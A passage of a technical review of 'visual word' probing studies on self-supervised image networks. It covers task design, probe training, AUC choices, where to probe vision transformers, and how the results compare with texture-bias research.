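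In the extended version, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues replaced size with two other properties, compactness and colour variation. Compactness compares the area A of a superpixel with the area of a circle that has the same perimeter P. Such a circle has radius P/2π and area P²/4π, so

compactness = 4πA / P²

A circle gets the maximum score of 1, and long or ragged shapes score close to 0. A square of 10 by 10 pixels has an area of 100 and a perimeter of 40, so it scores 1,257/1,600, or 0.785. A 1 by 10 strip has an area of 10 and a perimeter of 22, so it scores 126/484, or 0.26. With four equal bins from 0 to 1, the square would fall in the top bin and the strip in the second from the bottom.

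Perimeter is awkward to measure on a pixel grid. The figures above count the outer edges of pixels. Counting boundary pixels instead gives the square a perimeter of 36 and a compactness of 0.97. It gives the strip a perimeter of 10 and a compactness of 1.26, although compactness should never exceed 1. Counting edges misjudges round shapes, because a disc made of pixels has a staircase outline as long as that of the square around it. The disc's compactness comes out near 0.62, below the square's 0.785, although a circle should be the most compact shape. Bin limits chosen with one way of counting therefore don't transfer to another.

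Stretching also makes compactness harder to probe. A strip of 30 by 90 pixels has a compactness of 0.59, but ACE's procedure stretches it into a square before the network receives it, so a probe would have to recover the original shape from the distortion of the contents.

Colour variation measures how much the pixels in a superpixel differ in colour. It is low for a patch of clear sky and high for a patch of flowers. If it is computed in the usual way, as the spread around the patch's average colour, it ignores how the colours are arranged, so a patch with a black left half and a white right half has the same colour variation as a fine black-and-white checkerboard.

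These changes move the task further from language, because written words have no equivalent of compactness or colour variation. Compactness also depends on SLIC's settings, since raising m makes every superpixel rounder whatever the photograph shows.

### Semantic Odd Man Out

In this task, the group alters half of the photographs, and the probe predicts from the representation whether a photograph is altered. In the 2021 version, they alter a photograph by replacing one randomly chosen superpixel with one of similar shape but a different visual word from another photograph. The score is the AUC of a single yes/no probe.

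In the toy photograph, replacing the W3 superpixel with one from W2 changes the word content from (1, 1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1, 0) and leaves the length at 3. Replacing one of the three W1 superpixels with one from W2 gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and a length of 4. Either list of words could occur in an untouched photograph, so a probe can succeed only if the representation reflects which contents belong together, or if it picks up traces of the editing.

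A patch pasted into a photograph can bring a sudden change of lighting, sharpness or perspective at its border. Replacing a word in a sentence, as Conneau and colleagues did when they replaced "ploy" with "spoonful", leaves no such traces. Choosing a donor patch of similar shape reduces the damage, much as Conneau and colleagues chose words that formed equally common pairs with their neighbours, but it doesn't ensure that the lighting matches.

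The alteration is also smaller in images than in sentences. One word makes up 3.6% to 20% of a sentence of 5 to 28 words. One superpixel covers about 6.7% of a photograph at the coarsest of the three segmentations, 2% at the middle one and 1.25% at the finest. A random superpixel may also be in a corner of the background, where a person would hardly notice the change.

In the extended version, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues biased the choice of superpixel towards the centre of the photograph, where photographers usually place the subject. They also split the task by co-occurrence, or how often visual words appear in the same photographs. In the "close" version, the new patch comes from a word that often appears with the other words in the photograph, and in the "far" version it comes from one that rarely does. In a photograph of a lawn, for example, a patch of leaves is a close replacement and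 a piece of a keyboard is a far one.

Separating close replacements from far ones helps explain a low score. The label records only that the photograph was edited, and some edited photographs remain plausible, like the sentence in which "onion" replaces "cork". If a probe detects far replacements much better than close ones, the representation probably holds information about which things go together. Equal scores would suggest that the probe is detecting the pasted border, which both versions share.

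Conneau and colleagues took two further precautions worth copying. They never included a sentence in both its original and altered forms, and they never used the same replacement in both training and test data. The image equivalent is to take the donor patches for the test photographs from photographs that weren't used to train the probe. Otherwise the probe could learn to recognise particular patches.

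### Mutual Word Content

The fifth task, which appears only in the extended version, takes a pair of photographs and tests whether sharing a visual word goes along with having similar representations. For example, the toy photograph, with word content (1, 1, 0, 1), shares W1 and W3 with a photograph whose word content is (0, 1, 1, 1).

Mutual Word Content would not meet the criteria of Conneau and colleagues, who required every task to use the representation of a single sentence because that makes results easier to interpret and works for any network. It is less simple, but it describes how the representations are arranged relative to each other, which a probe on one photograph at a time doesn't show directly.

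The result is an attraction coefficient, a fitted slope that relates whether photographs share a word to how close their representations are. A word "attracts" if photographs that share it have closer representations. A coefficient of 0 means that sharing the word makes no difference, and 0.5 has no special meaning because the coefficient isn't an AUC.

The sign of the coefficient is puzzling. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues list attraction as positive, with values up to 1.928, but their definition of the slope implies that it should be negative, as it would be in any fit that uses distance. Suppose two pairs of photographs that share the grass word are 0.4 and 0.6 apart, and two pairs that don't are 0.8 and 1.0 apart. The average distance falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when the pairs share the word, so the slope is −0.4. A logistic regression that predicts sharing from distance would have a negative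 slope too.

They may have reversed the sign so that a higher number means more attraction, or computed similarity instead of distance. Either way, the ranking of words by attraction stays the same. The size of the numbers also needs explaining. Cosine distance, a common choice for representations, runs only from 0 to 2, so an average difference of 1.9 would mean that the representations of photographs with a shared word point in nearly the same direction and all others in nearly the opposite one, which is hard to believe. It is more plausible that 1.928 is the slope of a logistic regression, in which case one more unit of similarity multiplies the odds of sharing the word by e^1.928, or about 6.9.

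The scale matters when comparing models. If one network's representations are twice as long as another's but arranged identically, every Euclidean distance doubles. A slope that predicts distance then doubles too, and a logistic slope that predicts sharing from distance halves. Anyone using the coefficients should look in the code for the distance measure, any rescaling and any change of sign. A quick check is to compare the average distance for pairs that share a word with the average for pairs that don't. The 50,000 validation photographs form about 1.25 billion pairs, so the comparison should use a random sample.

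Sharing a visual word is also correlated with belonging to the same class. Two photographs of sheep tend to both contain grass, but their representations may be close because both show sheep rather than because of the grass.

### Training the probes

All the classification tasks use logistic regression. For a yes/no task, training looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

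where the sum runs over the training examples, p is the probability of "yes" that the probe computes, and y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With 2,048 numbers in x, each yes/no probe has 2,049 values to fit.

For a task with several bins, the probe computes one weighted sum per bin and turns the sums into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by the total. This lets a linear probe identify a bin in the middle of a range. Suppose a representation stores a photograph's length along one direction, as a number t. A probe could give the short bin the score 0, the medium bin t − 1 and the long bin 2t − 4. The short bin then has the highest score when t is below 1, the long bin when t is above 3, and the medium bin in between. At t = 2 the scores are 0, 1 and 0, so the medium bin gets a probability of 58%.

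| Task in the 2021 version | Input to the network | Classes | Values to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word Content | photograph | yes/no for each of 100 words | 2,049 per word |
| Sentence Length | photograph | 5 bins | 10,245 |
| Character Bin | one superpixel | 6 bins | 12,294 |
| Semantic Odd Man Out | photograph, altered or intact | altered or intact | 2,049 |

The group fits the probes with LBFGS, an algorithm that chooses each step using the slope of the loss and an estimate of its curvature built from the last few steps. In the 2021 version, it runs for at most 1,000 iterations. The loss of a logistic regression is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and another solver should arrive at nearly the same probe if both run to convergence. This makes the results easier to reproduce than those of a probe with hidden layers.

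Conneau and colleagues built their data sets with the same number of examples in every class. Some visual words are rare in the photographs, so the visual-word group uses random oversampling, which repeats randomly chosen examples of the rarer class until the classes are equal in size. If a word occurs in 5,000 of 100,000 photographs, each of the 5,000 appears 19 times on average. Without oversampling, a probe for a rare word can reach a low loss by giving every photograph a small probability of containing the word.

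For a yes/no probe, oversampling mainly raises the constant b, which raises all the probabilities together and hardly changes their order. The AUC depends only on that order, so oversampling matters less here than it would if the score were accuracy. Oversampling before splitting the data can do harm, because copies of one photograph then end up in both the training and validation sets. The group avoids this by keeping ImageNet's standard split. There is no third set, though, so tuning any setting on the validation photographs would slightly inflate the scores. Conneau and colleagues kept 10,000 sentences for tuning and another 10,000 for testing.

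The AUC compares two groups, so tasks with five or six bins need a multiclass form. The 2021 version uses the one-vs-rest AUC, which compares each bin with all the others and averages the results. The extended version uses the one-vs-one AUC, which compares every pair of bins (ten pairs for five bins) and averages the results.

The one-vs-rest AUC, which Basaj and colleagues chose because it resists class imbalance, does so only partly because it depends on the proportions of the other classes. Suppose a probe separates the shortest photographs from the next bin with an AUC of 0.70 and from the longest photographs with an AUC of 0.95. If 90% of the other photographs are in the next bin and 10% are in the longest, the one-vs-rest AUC is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.725. If the proportions are reversed, it is 0.925, though the probe is equally good. Averaging the two pairwise AUCs, as the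 one-vs-one AUC does, gives 0.825 whatever the proportions. The one-vs-one AUC is therefore better for comparing data sets with different class proportions, and Sentence Length scores from the two versions of the work shouldn't be compared directly.

Both kinds of AUC ignore the order of the bins. Confusing the shortest photographs with the longest therefore lowers a probe's score as much as confusing neighbouring bins to the same degree, although the first mistake is far worse.

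### Which vector to probe

All the probes above depend on which layer of the network supplies the representation. The group used the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 throughout. ResNet-50's convolutional layers end with a 7 by 7 grid over the photograph, with 2,048 values for each cell. The network then averages each value over the 49 cells, and the probes receive the resulting 2,048 numbers.

The advantage is that the target task uses the same vector, so if a probe finds a visual word in it, the same information was available to the ImageNet classifier. The drawback is that averaging mixes the whole photograph together. Each grid cell corresponds to a step of 32 pixels, about the width of a superpixel when SLIC aims for 50 per image. If replacing one superpixel changed exactly one cell, the average would move by only 1/49 of that cell's change. Neighbouring cells respond to overlapping regions,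 so the real effect is larger, but the rest of the picture still dilutes the effect of a small patch. This matters most for Semantic Odd Man Out, where the answer depends on one patch.

The visual words come from a middle layer of GoogLeNet, while the probes use the final vector of ResNet-50. Middle layers usually hold more information about textures and parts, so an earlier layer of ResNet-50 might well predict the words better. In that case, the network computes information that its final vector may no longer contain.

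Most research on this choice now concerns vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts a photograph into a grid of squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and keeps one vector, or token, for each. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. Many models add an extra token, called CLS, that belongs to no square and collects information about the whole image. Anyone who probes such a model has to choose a layer, a place within the layer, and a way to turn 196 vectors into one.

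Studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about which layer is best to probe. Skean and colleagues found that middle layers helped in vision models that learn by predicting an image piece by piece, but that the final layer was best in other kinds of vision model. Bolya and colleagues found the best representations in the middle layers of contrastive models. Uselis and Oh found a similar pattern in supervised models, especially when the test images differed from the training images.

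Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, argue that these studies searched too coarsely, because they treated each layer as a single unit. A transformer layer, or block, takes the tokens x and computes

y = x + attention(norm(x))

output = y + FC2(act(FC1(norm(y))))

Attention lets the tokens exchange information. FC1 is a linear map that usually expands each token to a longer vector, act is a simple nonlinear function, and FC2 is a linear map back to the original length. The block's output, called the residual stream, is the running total that the next block receives. Researchers normally probe it after the last block, but Odonnat and colleagues recorded eight points in every block.

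They tested 15 vision models, with between 22 million and 7 billion parameters, on 18 image classification data sets, for a total of 270 pairs of model and data set and nearly 90,000 probes. They averaged the patch tokens and left out the CLS token, since some models don't have one. They rescaled each feature and trained a logistic regression, much like the probes in the visual word studies. For each pair, they compared every location with the residual stream after the last block.

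The best location improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. It was the output of act in 64.8% of the 270 pairs and the usual residual stream in only 5.9%. Searching hundreds of locations for every new data set is impractical, so Odonnat and colleagues also tested a fixed rule of probing act in the last block of vision models. This rule beat the usual choice in 63.7% of the pairs and recovered 41.9% of the gain from the best location. Searching for the best layer recovered only 31.9% of that gain when probing the residual stream, compared with 78.1% when probing act.

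The average gains are modest, and they are smaller for models with more extensive training. The figures below are averages over the 18 data sets for the 307-million-parameter version of each model.

| Model | Usual choice, accuracy | Gain from act in the last block | Gain from the best location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (supervised) | 66.0% | +2.3 points | +4.4 points |
| DINOv2 (self-supervised) | 78.0% | +1.3 points | +2.4 points |
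| DINOv3 (self-supervised) | 79.8% | +0.4 points | +1.7 points |
| AIMv2 (predicts images piece by piece) | 79.4% | +0.7 points | +1.8 points |

Results on single data sets vary much more. With DINOv3, the fixed rule gained 5.8 points on wildlife photographs from camera traps. It lost 1.8 points on a set of aircraft models, where the best location would have gained 4.1. The gains were largest on data that differ most from ordinary photographs, such as quick drawings. When Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean images and tested them on increasingly corrupted ones, the best location moved to earlier layers.

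Two points limit what this implies for probing as a way to explain networks. First, the gain from the best location is an upper bound, as Odonnat and colleagues stress, because they picked that location by looking at the test results. A model with 24 blocks has 192 locations, so the best one will look good partly by luck. Second, the output of act is usually longer than the residual stream, often four times as long, so its probe has more weights to fit. Some of the gain may come from the bigger probe instead of better information. A fair comparison would first reduce both vectors to the same length.

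Advice on where to probe also doesn't carry over from language models to image models. In nine language models, the best fixed choice was the normalised input to FC1 about 60% of the way through the network, which improved accuracy by 2.44 points on average and recovered 86% of the possible gain. An image-model study that copies its probing location from work on text may therefore miss the best one.

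The way of combining the tokens matters as well, and how much depends on the training method. Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, compared three ways of testing a frozen model on ImageNet. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier trains nothing and gives each image the label that is most common among the images with the most similar representations. A linear probe trains one layer on a single vector for the image. An attentive probe also learns which tokens to weight most heavily:

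a_i = exp(q·x_i) / Σ_k exp(q·x_k)

Here x_i is the i-th token and q is a vector that the probe learns. The probe classifies the sum of the tokens weighted by a_i. Suppose only one of 196 tokens shows a dog's nose. A plain average gives that token a weight of about 0.5%. If q·x is 5 for that token and 0 for all the others, the attentive probe gives it 43%.

| Model | k-nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
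|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 58.2% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| DINO | 76.1% | 77.3% | 77.8% |

MAE learns by reconstructing hidden squares of an image, so its information sits mostly in the individual tokens. DINO learns to give different views of one image matching representations, which produces a good vector for the whole image. MAE scores 18 points below DINO with nearest neighbours but 1.5 points above it with an attentive probe, so the kind of probe can reverse a ranking. The MAE model is also larger, so we can't tell from the table which training method is better.

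MoCo v1, SimCLR v2, BYOL and SwAV belong to the same broad family as DINO, so a single pooled vector suits them fairly well. The original setup would be unfair to a model like MAE, because a low Word Content score might just mean that averaging had diluted its information.

The group's logistic regression measures what information remains in the vector that the ImageNet classifier uses. An attentive probe learns for itself how to combine the tokens, so it measures what they contain before they are combined. It still seems suited to visual words, which are tied to particular patches. Psomas and colleagues designed a compact version with several learned vectors in place of one, and with eight of them the probe attended to separate regions, such as the tails, beaks and feet of birds. They also found that attentive probes differ widely in design and often have far more parameters than they need,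 which makes scores from different studies hard to compare.

A new study of visual words in a vision transformer could reasonably report results for the usual averaged vector from the last block, to stay comparable with the target task, and for the output of `act` in the same block. Any search over layers should use photographs set aside for that purpose, and the final scores should come from photographs not used in the search.

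## What the probes found

Before the group could tell which kinds of visual word the four networks represent well, volunteers had to describe the words.

### How people gave the words a meaning

For the extended version, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues took their terms from David Marr, who described seeing as a sequence of stages. The primal sketch first records changes across the flat image, such as edges and differences in light. The 2.5D sketch then describes the visible surfaces from the viewer's position. Finally, the 3D model describes an object as a solid, so the viewer can imagine the side facing away.

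The group drew six features from these stages. Four belong to the primal sketch: brightness, which might group patches of night sky; colour, which might group patches of ripe orange; texture, as in gravel; and lines, as in a window blind. Shape represents the 2.5D sketch and is a flat outline, such as a leaf's. Form represents the 3D model and is the impression of a solid body, such as a wheel seen at an angle. Only shape is a loose match with Marr, because his 2.5D sketch records the distance and slant of each surface, which is much more than a flat outline.

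Forty volunteers rated 20 of the 50 words. For each word, they looked at 12 superpixels and rated how much each of six features contributed, using seven-point scales. A word can therefore rank high on several features. In the 97-person survey that Oleszkiewicz and colleagues ran for the amnesic probing paper, for example, grass ranked high mainly on colour and texture. This overlap matters for any comparison of "texture words" with "line words". If five words represent each feature, as in the amnesic probing paper, the six features need 30 words in total, so some of the 20 rated words must represent more than one feature.

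Twelve superpixels are also a small sample of a word. A word merges 120 concepts on average, and ACE keeps up to 40 superpixels per concept, so a word can contain as many as 4,800. If a tenth of them show something quite different from the rest, a random twelve will miss them all 28% of the time. The volunteers would then rate a more uniform set of superpixels than the one the probes have to predict.

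The shape ratings are ambiguous because volunteers see irregular patches cut out of their surroundings, and SLIC's settings partly determine the outlines of those patches. A volunteer who rates shape highly may be responding to an object in the patch, such as a leaf, or to the outline of the patch itself.

The 2021 paper included a smaller study of texture alone. Basaj and colleagues took the five visual words that the probes predicted best, averaged over the four models, and the five they predicted worst. Volunteers saw distinct, non-uniform textures in the best five and more uniform textures in the worst five.

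### The scores of 2021

These results come from the first version of the work, which used 100 visual words. The four probe columns show AUCs. The bottom row, calculated from the other rows, gives the correlation between each probe's scores and ImageNet accuracy.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Word Content | Sentence Length | Character Bin | Odd Man Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 60.6% | 0.790 | 0.868 | 0.937 | 0.559 |
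| SimCLR v2 | 71.7% | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.964 | 0.625 |
| BYOL | 72.3% | 0.795 | 0.876 | 0.961 | 0.615 |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 0.761 | 0.838 | 0.956 | 0.530 |
| Correlation with accuracy | | −0.37 | −0.36 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

SimCLR v2 leads on every probe, although SwAV is the best model on ImageNet. MoCo v1 trails SwAV by almost 15 points on ImageNet but beats it on three of the four probes.

Basaj and colleagues take the Word Content scores of up to 0.80 as evidence of strong semantic knowledge in all four models. They also conclude that this knowledge contributes only partly to ImageNet accuracy, because models with very different accuracy have similar scores.

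The second point may have a more mundane explanation. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, such as dog breeds, and telling two terriers apart takes detail that a dictionary of 100 words doesn't record. Photos of both show fur, ears and perhaps grass, so a model could get much better at separating terriers without getting any better at detecting fur.

The level of 0.80 is hard to interpret too, because some of the labels are wrong. Let a be the share of photographs labelled "yes" that don't contain the word, and b the share labelled "no" that do. If the errors are unrelated to the probe's output, then

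observed AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2

With a and b both at 20%, a perfect probe would score 0.6 × 1 + 0.2, or 0.80. The published score could therefore come from an excellent representation with bad labels or a mediocre representation with good labels. The formula is only a guide, because real labelling errors fall on patches that look alike, but a person could estimate a and b by checking a few hundred photographs per word by hand.

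Probes for Sentence Length, the number of distinct visual words in a photograph, had AUCs between 0.838 and 0.877. When Basaj and colleagues looked at which bins the probes confused, they found that BYOL was weaker on simple photographs despite its good overall score, while SwAV did especially well on them even though its overall score was the lowest. The ranking of the models on this task therefore depends on which photographs are considered.

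The probes score highest on Character Bin, where they predict the size of a single superpixel from its representation. Basaj and colleagues suggest that the networks encode the approximate shape of a patch. But the probe could equally be using the amount of grey around the patch, and the paper reports no comparison with a network that has random weights.

Character Bin is also an exception to the 2021 paper's statement that the probes don't correlate with ImageNet accuracy. Its correlation of 0.87 is the only strong one in the table. With only four models, though, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, so 0.87 isn't good evidence of a link, and the other three correlations can't establish that there is none. The two negative correlations depend entirely on SwAV, and among the remaining three models the Word Content score rises slightly with accuracy. The table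 does support the narrower claim that the best classifier of the four was not the best at encoding visual words.

### Odd Man Out, where the versions disagree most

In 2021 the probes mostly failed to tell altered photographs from intact ones. SwAV scored 0.530, barely above chance, and even SimCLR v2 reached only 0.625. Basaj and colleagues concluded that self-supervised representations do not retain information about semantic consistency well, and warned that this might be a risk because small alterations can change a model's prediction.

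The researchers also inspected by hand photographs that the probes had classified with more than 80% certainty. With SimCLR v2, the probe usually detected alterations that people notice easily and missed those that blended in without disturbing large areas of colour or texture. With SwAV, it missed many obvious ones. The choice of replacement word made no clear difference, so they concluded that detection depended on how much the picture was damaged.

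In the extended version, the AUC rose to between 0.82 and 0.88 when the replaced superpixels were near the centre of the photograph. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues note that this contradicts the earlier result.

A change in AUC from 0.6 to 0.85 is larger than it may look. If a probe's scores for altered and for intact photographs follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

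d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The 2021 scores correspond to distances between 0.1 and 0.45, so the curves overlap almost completely. The later ones correspond to distances between 1.3 and 1.7.

Both sets of scores can be right. Suppose the subject fills a quarter of a photograph, and a probe detects replaced patches on the subject with an AUC of 0.85 but does no better than chance (0.5) on the background. If the replaced patch is chosen at random, a quarter of the replacements fall on the subject, and the overall AUC is 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.59, which is in the middle of the 2021 range. If this explanation is correct, the 2021 scores mostly reflect where the patches fell, and the paper's conclusion about semantic consistency was too broad.

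The higher scores don't establish the opposite conclusion, though. The probe may be detecting the pasted border, which affects the final vector more in the middle of the photograph than in a corner because more cells of ResNet-50's last grid respond to the centre. Centring could therefore raise the probe's score even if the representation held no information about which things belong together. The extended version also changed the vocabulary and sorted the replacements by how often words occur together, so position isn't the only difference. Running random and central replacements with the same 50 words would isolate the effect of position.

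The 2021 paper offered an incorrect explanation for the differences between models, based on the projection head, a set of extra layers that researchers discard after training. Contrastive training encourages a network to drop anything that differs between two views of a photograph, such as a colour shift. With a projection head, this loss can happen in the extra layers, so the 2,048 numbers below them keep more detail. Basaj and colleagues wrote that SimCLR v2 and BYOL train with a projection head and that SwAV and MoCo v1 don't. They suggested that this might explain why the first pair spotted alterations better.

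But SwAV does have a projection head. Caron and colleagues describe it as a two-layer network that maps the ResNet's output to 128 numbers, and they list it among the improvements they adopted from SimCLR. The extended version corrects this in its table of model properties. With the correction, the three models with a projection head score 0.625, 0.615 and 0.530, while MoCo v1 scores 0.559 without one, so the head can't account for the order of the scores.

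SwAV's training crops might make it less sensitive to a patch that is out of place. Besides two large views of each photograph, SwAV uses several small ones, each covering between 5% and 14% of the area, and learns to predict the cluster code of a large view from a small one. Training a network to give a corner of a photograph the same code as the whole does little to make it detect an out-of-place patch. Nobody in these studies tested this idea, but it would be easy to compare SwAV networks trained with and without the small crops.

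### Other results of the extended version

On Word Content, the extended version's 50 words gave AUCs between 0.793 and 0.811. SwAV again led on none of the probes, but the range of Word Content scores narrowed from 0.039 in 2021 to 0.018, so SwAV trailed the leader by at most that much. More than half of its earlier deficit disappeared when the group replaced 100 words from 55 classes with 50 words from all 1,000 classes. The networks were the same, so that part of the deficit came from the dictionary or the choice of classes.

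The group then combined the Word Content scores with the volunteers' ratings. Words that volunteers rated as depending most on lines and form were easier to predict than words that depended most on texture. In SimCLR v2, for example, the amnesic probing paper reports similar levels of information about lines and form.

Because the ratings cover only 20 words, one well-predicted word with strong lines could noticeably change a feature's average. Labelling errors may also affect some features more than others. The formula above applies to each word separately, and a plain patch is probably easier to mislabel than a wheel, because wall, sky and calm water can all produce smooth patches of similar colour. If texture words are mislabelled more often, their probes will score lower even when the representation is equally good.

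On Mutual Word Content, 45 of the 50 words attract, meaning that photographs sharing the word have closer representations. If the words were independent and each equally likely to attract or repel, 45 or more would attract about twice in a billion tries. The real probability is higher because words occur together, but chance is clearly not the explanation.

The words' own contribution is less clear, because photographs that share a word often share a class too. Comparing same-class pairs that share a word with same-class pairs that don't would settle this. Until someone does that, the results for the 45 words mainly confirm that the vocabulary and the representations divide up ImageNet in compatible ways.

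The extended version appeared as a journal article in *IEEE Access* in 2023, listed under Oleszkiewicz and colleagues.

### Small gaps and no error bars

Neither version reports error bars for its probing scores, and many of the gaps are small. In the 2021 table, SimCLR v2 beats BYOL by 0.005 on Word Content, 0.001 on Sentence Length, 0.003 on Character Bin and 0.010 on Odd Man Out. The 2021 paper still lists SimCLR v2's lead on all the tasks as one of its three main conclusions.

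Whether 0.010 is a real difference depends first on how many photographs the researchers scored. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, but only 2,750 belong to the 55 classes of the 2021 study, and the main text doesn't make clear which set the researchers used. With half of the photographs altered and an AUC near 0.62, the standard error of one Odd Man Out score is about 0.011 for 2,750 photographs and 0.0025 for 50,000. The error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.4 times as large if their errors are independent. The lead of 0.010 is therefore smaller than its error with 2,750 photographs and about three times its error with 50,000. Using the same photographs for all four probes reduces the error somewhat, and resampling the photographs would give a proper estimate.

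This accounts only for the random sampling of photographs. The clustering also starts from random centres, so rebuilding the dictionary would produce different words, and the altered photographs contain randomly chosen patches. Rerunning the procedure with five dictionaries would show how much the scores vary. SwAV's deficit shrank between versions, which suggests that they vary by more than 0.010.

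The same AUC gap also reflects a larger difference in quality near the top of the scale. By the bell-curve formula, the 0.027 gap between MoCo v1 and SimCLR v2 on Character Bin corresponds to a change in distance of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, and the 0.039 gap between SwAV and SimCLR v2 on Word Content to roughly 0.2. These figures are approximate because both scores are averages over several probes or classes. They suggest that MoCo v1's weakness on superpixel size is larger than SwAV's weakness on word content, although the paper gives it less attention.

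The group tested one trained network per method, and the networks differ in more than the method, so a gap between two networks may not reflect a difference between the methods. Caron and colleagues report that SwAV reaches 72.1% on ImageNet after 100 passes through the training data and 75.3% after 800. In a separate comparison, adding the small crops raised SwAV's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.1%. The same crops also improved SimCLR by 2.4 points. Both SwAV gains are larger than the 3.0 points that separate SwAV from BYOL in the table above. A longer run or another cropping scheme may well move the probing scores by a few hundredths too. The results describe four particular networks, and it would be a stretch to draw general conclusions from them about clustering versus contrastive learning.

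Another study makes it plausible that the networks are so alike. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa et al., 2020) compared eight self-supervised networks with 24 networks trained on labels, using images that people had also classified. It measured how often two classifiers got the same images wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Errors overlapped as much between the self-supervised and supervised networks as within each group, and neither group's errors overlapped much with people's. If training with or without labels makes so little difference to which images a network gets wrong, four self-supervised training methods could easily produce networks that encode much the same visual words.

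### Texture, patterns and lines

The account of texture changed between the two versions. In 2021, Basaj and colleagues reasoned that the best-predicted words had distinct, non-uniform textures and suggested that self-supervised representations may be "pattern-biased". In the extended version, texture words rank behind those with strong lines and form.

The data may conflict less than the descriptions do. The 2021 volunteers rated only texture, so they could record a patch of stripes or honeycomb only as a distinct texture. Volunteers with six scales could instead rate the same patch highly for its lines. Having people rate the ten visual words from 2021 on all six scales would test this.

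The 2021 paper is also inconsistent about texture. According to the caption of its opening figure, some models focus more on texture and therefore achieve better accuracy on target tasks. But the paper's study found that MoCo v1, by far the weakest model on ImageNet, was the best at words with non-uniform textures, while SimCLR v2, BYOL and SwAV were above average on words with uniform ones. The caption can be true only if "texture" means uniform texture, but in most of the paper's discussion it means non-uniform texture.

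Geirhos and colleagues found that most self-supervised networks have a strong bias towards texture, although Basaj and colleagues describe their result as the opposite of a pattern bias. They used images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, and recorded whether the network answered "cat" or "elephant". People mostly go by the outline. Most of the self-supervised networks went by the skin, as networks trained on labels do. SimCLR did so less than the others, with 58.3% to 61.2% of its decisions following texture, about the same as the 60.7% of Inception-V3, a supervised network. A preference for texture in this sense agrees quite well with the 2021 finding about distinct patterns, but seems to contradict the extended version, which ranks texture last.

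The results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the two methods measure different things. A cue-conflict test measures which information determines a network's answer, while a probe measures which information can be read from its activations. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports both measurements on the same networks, which makes its experiment the most useful one for this question.

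They used 1,200 cue-conflict images with 16 possible shapes and 16 possible textures. To measure decisions, they defined a network's shape bias as the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

One version of ResNet-50 gave the texture's label for 41.1% of the images, the shape's label for 16.3%, and some other label for the remaining 42.6%. Its shape bias, the percentage of shape labels among the shape and texture labels, was 28% (16.3/57.4). AlexNet, an older and smaller network, had a shape bias of 37.5%.

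They then froze these networks and trained logistic regressions to predict either the shape or the texture of an image from the activations in a given layer. From AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probes identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in only 65.6%, even though AlexNet mostly classifies by texture. From ResNet-50's last grid of activations, the probes identified texture more often than shape, 80.9% to 66.2%. All four accuracies are far above the 6.25% expected from guessing.

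A network can therefore classify images by texture even if a probe reads lines and form from it more easily. The visual-word scores and the cue-conflict tests of Geirhos and colleagues can't refute each other. Hermann and colleagues also found that accuracy for shape fell when ResNet-50 averaged its grid into a single vector. The Warsaw and Kraków group probed the 2,048 numbers that this step produces, so probing the grid before averaging might raise the scores for shape and form further.

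The two lines of work also have only one network in common, MoCo v1. Geirhos and colleagues tested it along with its successor, the first version of SimCLR and three other contrastive models, but not SimCLR v2, BYOL or SwAV. The amnesic probing paper, which measures the drop in ImageNet accuracy after deleting words, likewise reports that its low ranking of texture is inconsistent with Geirhos and colleagues' results, except on MoCo v1. There is therefore little disagreement about the one network both groups studied.

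"Texture" also means different things in the two settings. In a cue-conflict image, an algorithm spreads the surface of one object over the whole picture, and the texture answer is the name of that object. In the visual vocabulary, a texture word is a set of small patches that volunteers thought had a characteristic surface. Elephant skin is a strong clue to an image's class, while a patch of plain wall or sky gives hardly any.

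Differences between self-supervised models may depend less on the method than on how it alters the training photographs. Hermann and colleagues found that SimCLR had the highest shape bias of the unsupervised ResNet-50 networks, at 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for the same architecture trained on labels. When they trained the supervised network with SimCLR's alterations (crops, colour distortion and blur), its shape bias rose to 40.4%, above SimCLR's own. In separate runs on a supervised ResNet-50, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 25.2% with blur alone and to 25.8% with colour distortion alone. Small crops lowered shape bias, presumably because a crop of a cat often loses the outline but keeps the fur.

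SwAV copies SimCLR's colour distortion and blur, which should favour shape, but its many small crops should favour texture. Someone could run a cue-conflict test on all four networks and compare the results with their probing scores feature by feature. That would show whether the models that classify by texture also have the most readable texture words, or whether the two are as loosely related in self-supervised networks as Hermann and colleagues found them to be in supervised ones.

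### Newer models

Title searches found no study from 2023 to 2026 that repeated the visual-word probes on image models, so it's unknown whether the small gaps or the weakness on texture words persist in vision transformers.

*Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), among the closest recent work, also trains probes on frozen representations, but for mid-level vision, which lies between detecting edges and naming objects and includes tasks such as judging how far away a surface is. Its probes often have to make a prediction for every part of the photograph, so they use the local activations of a ResNet or a transformer instead of one averaged vector.

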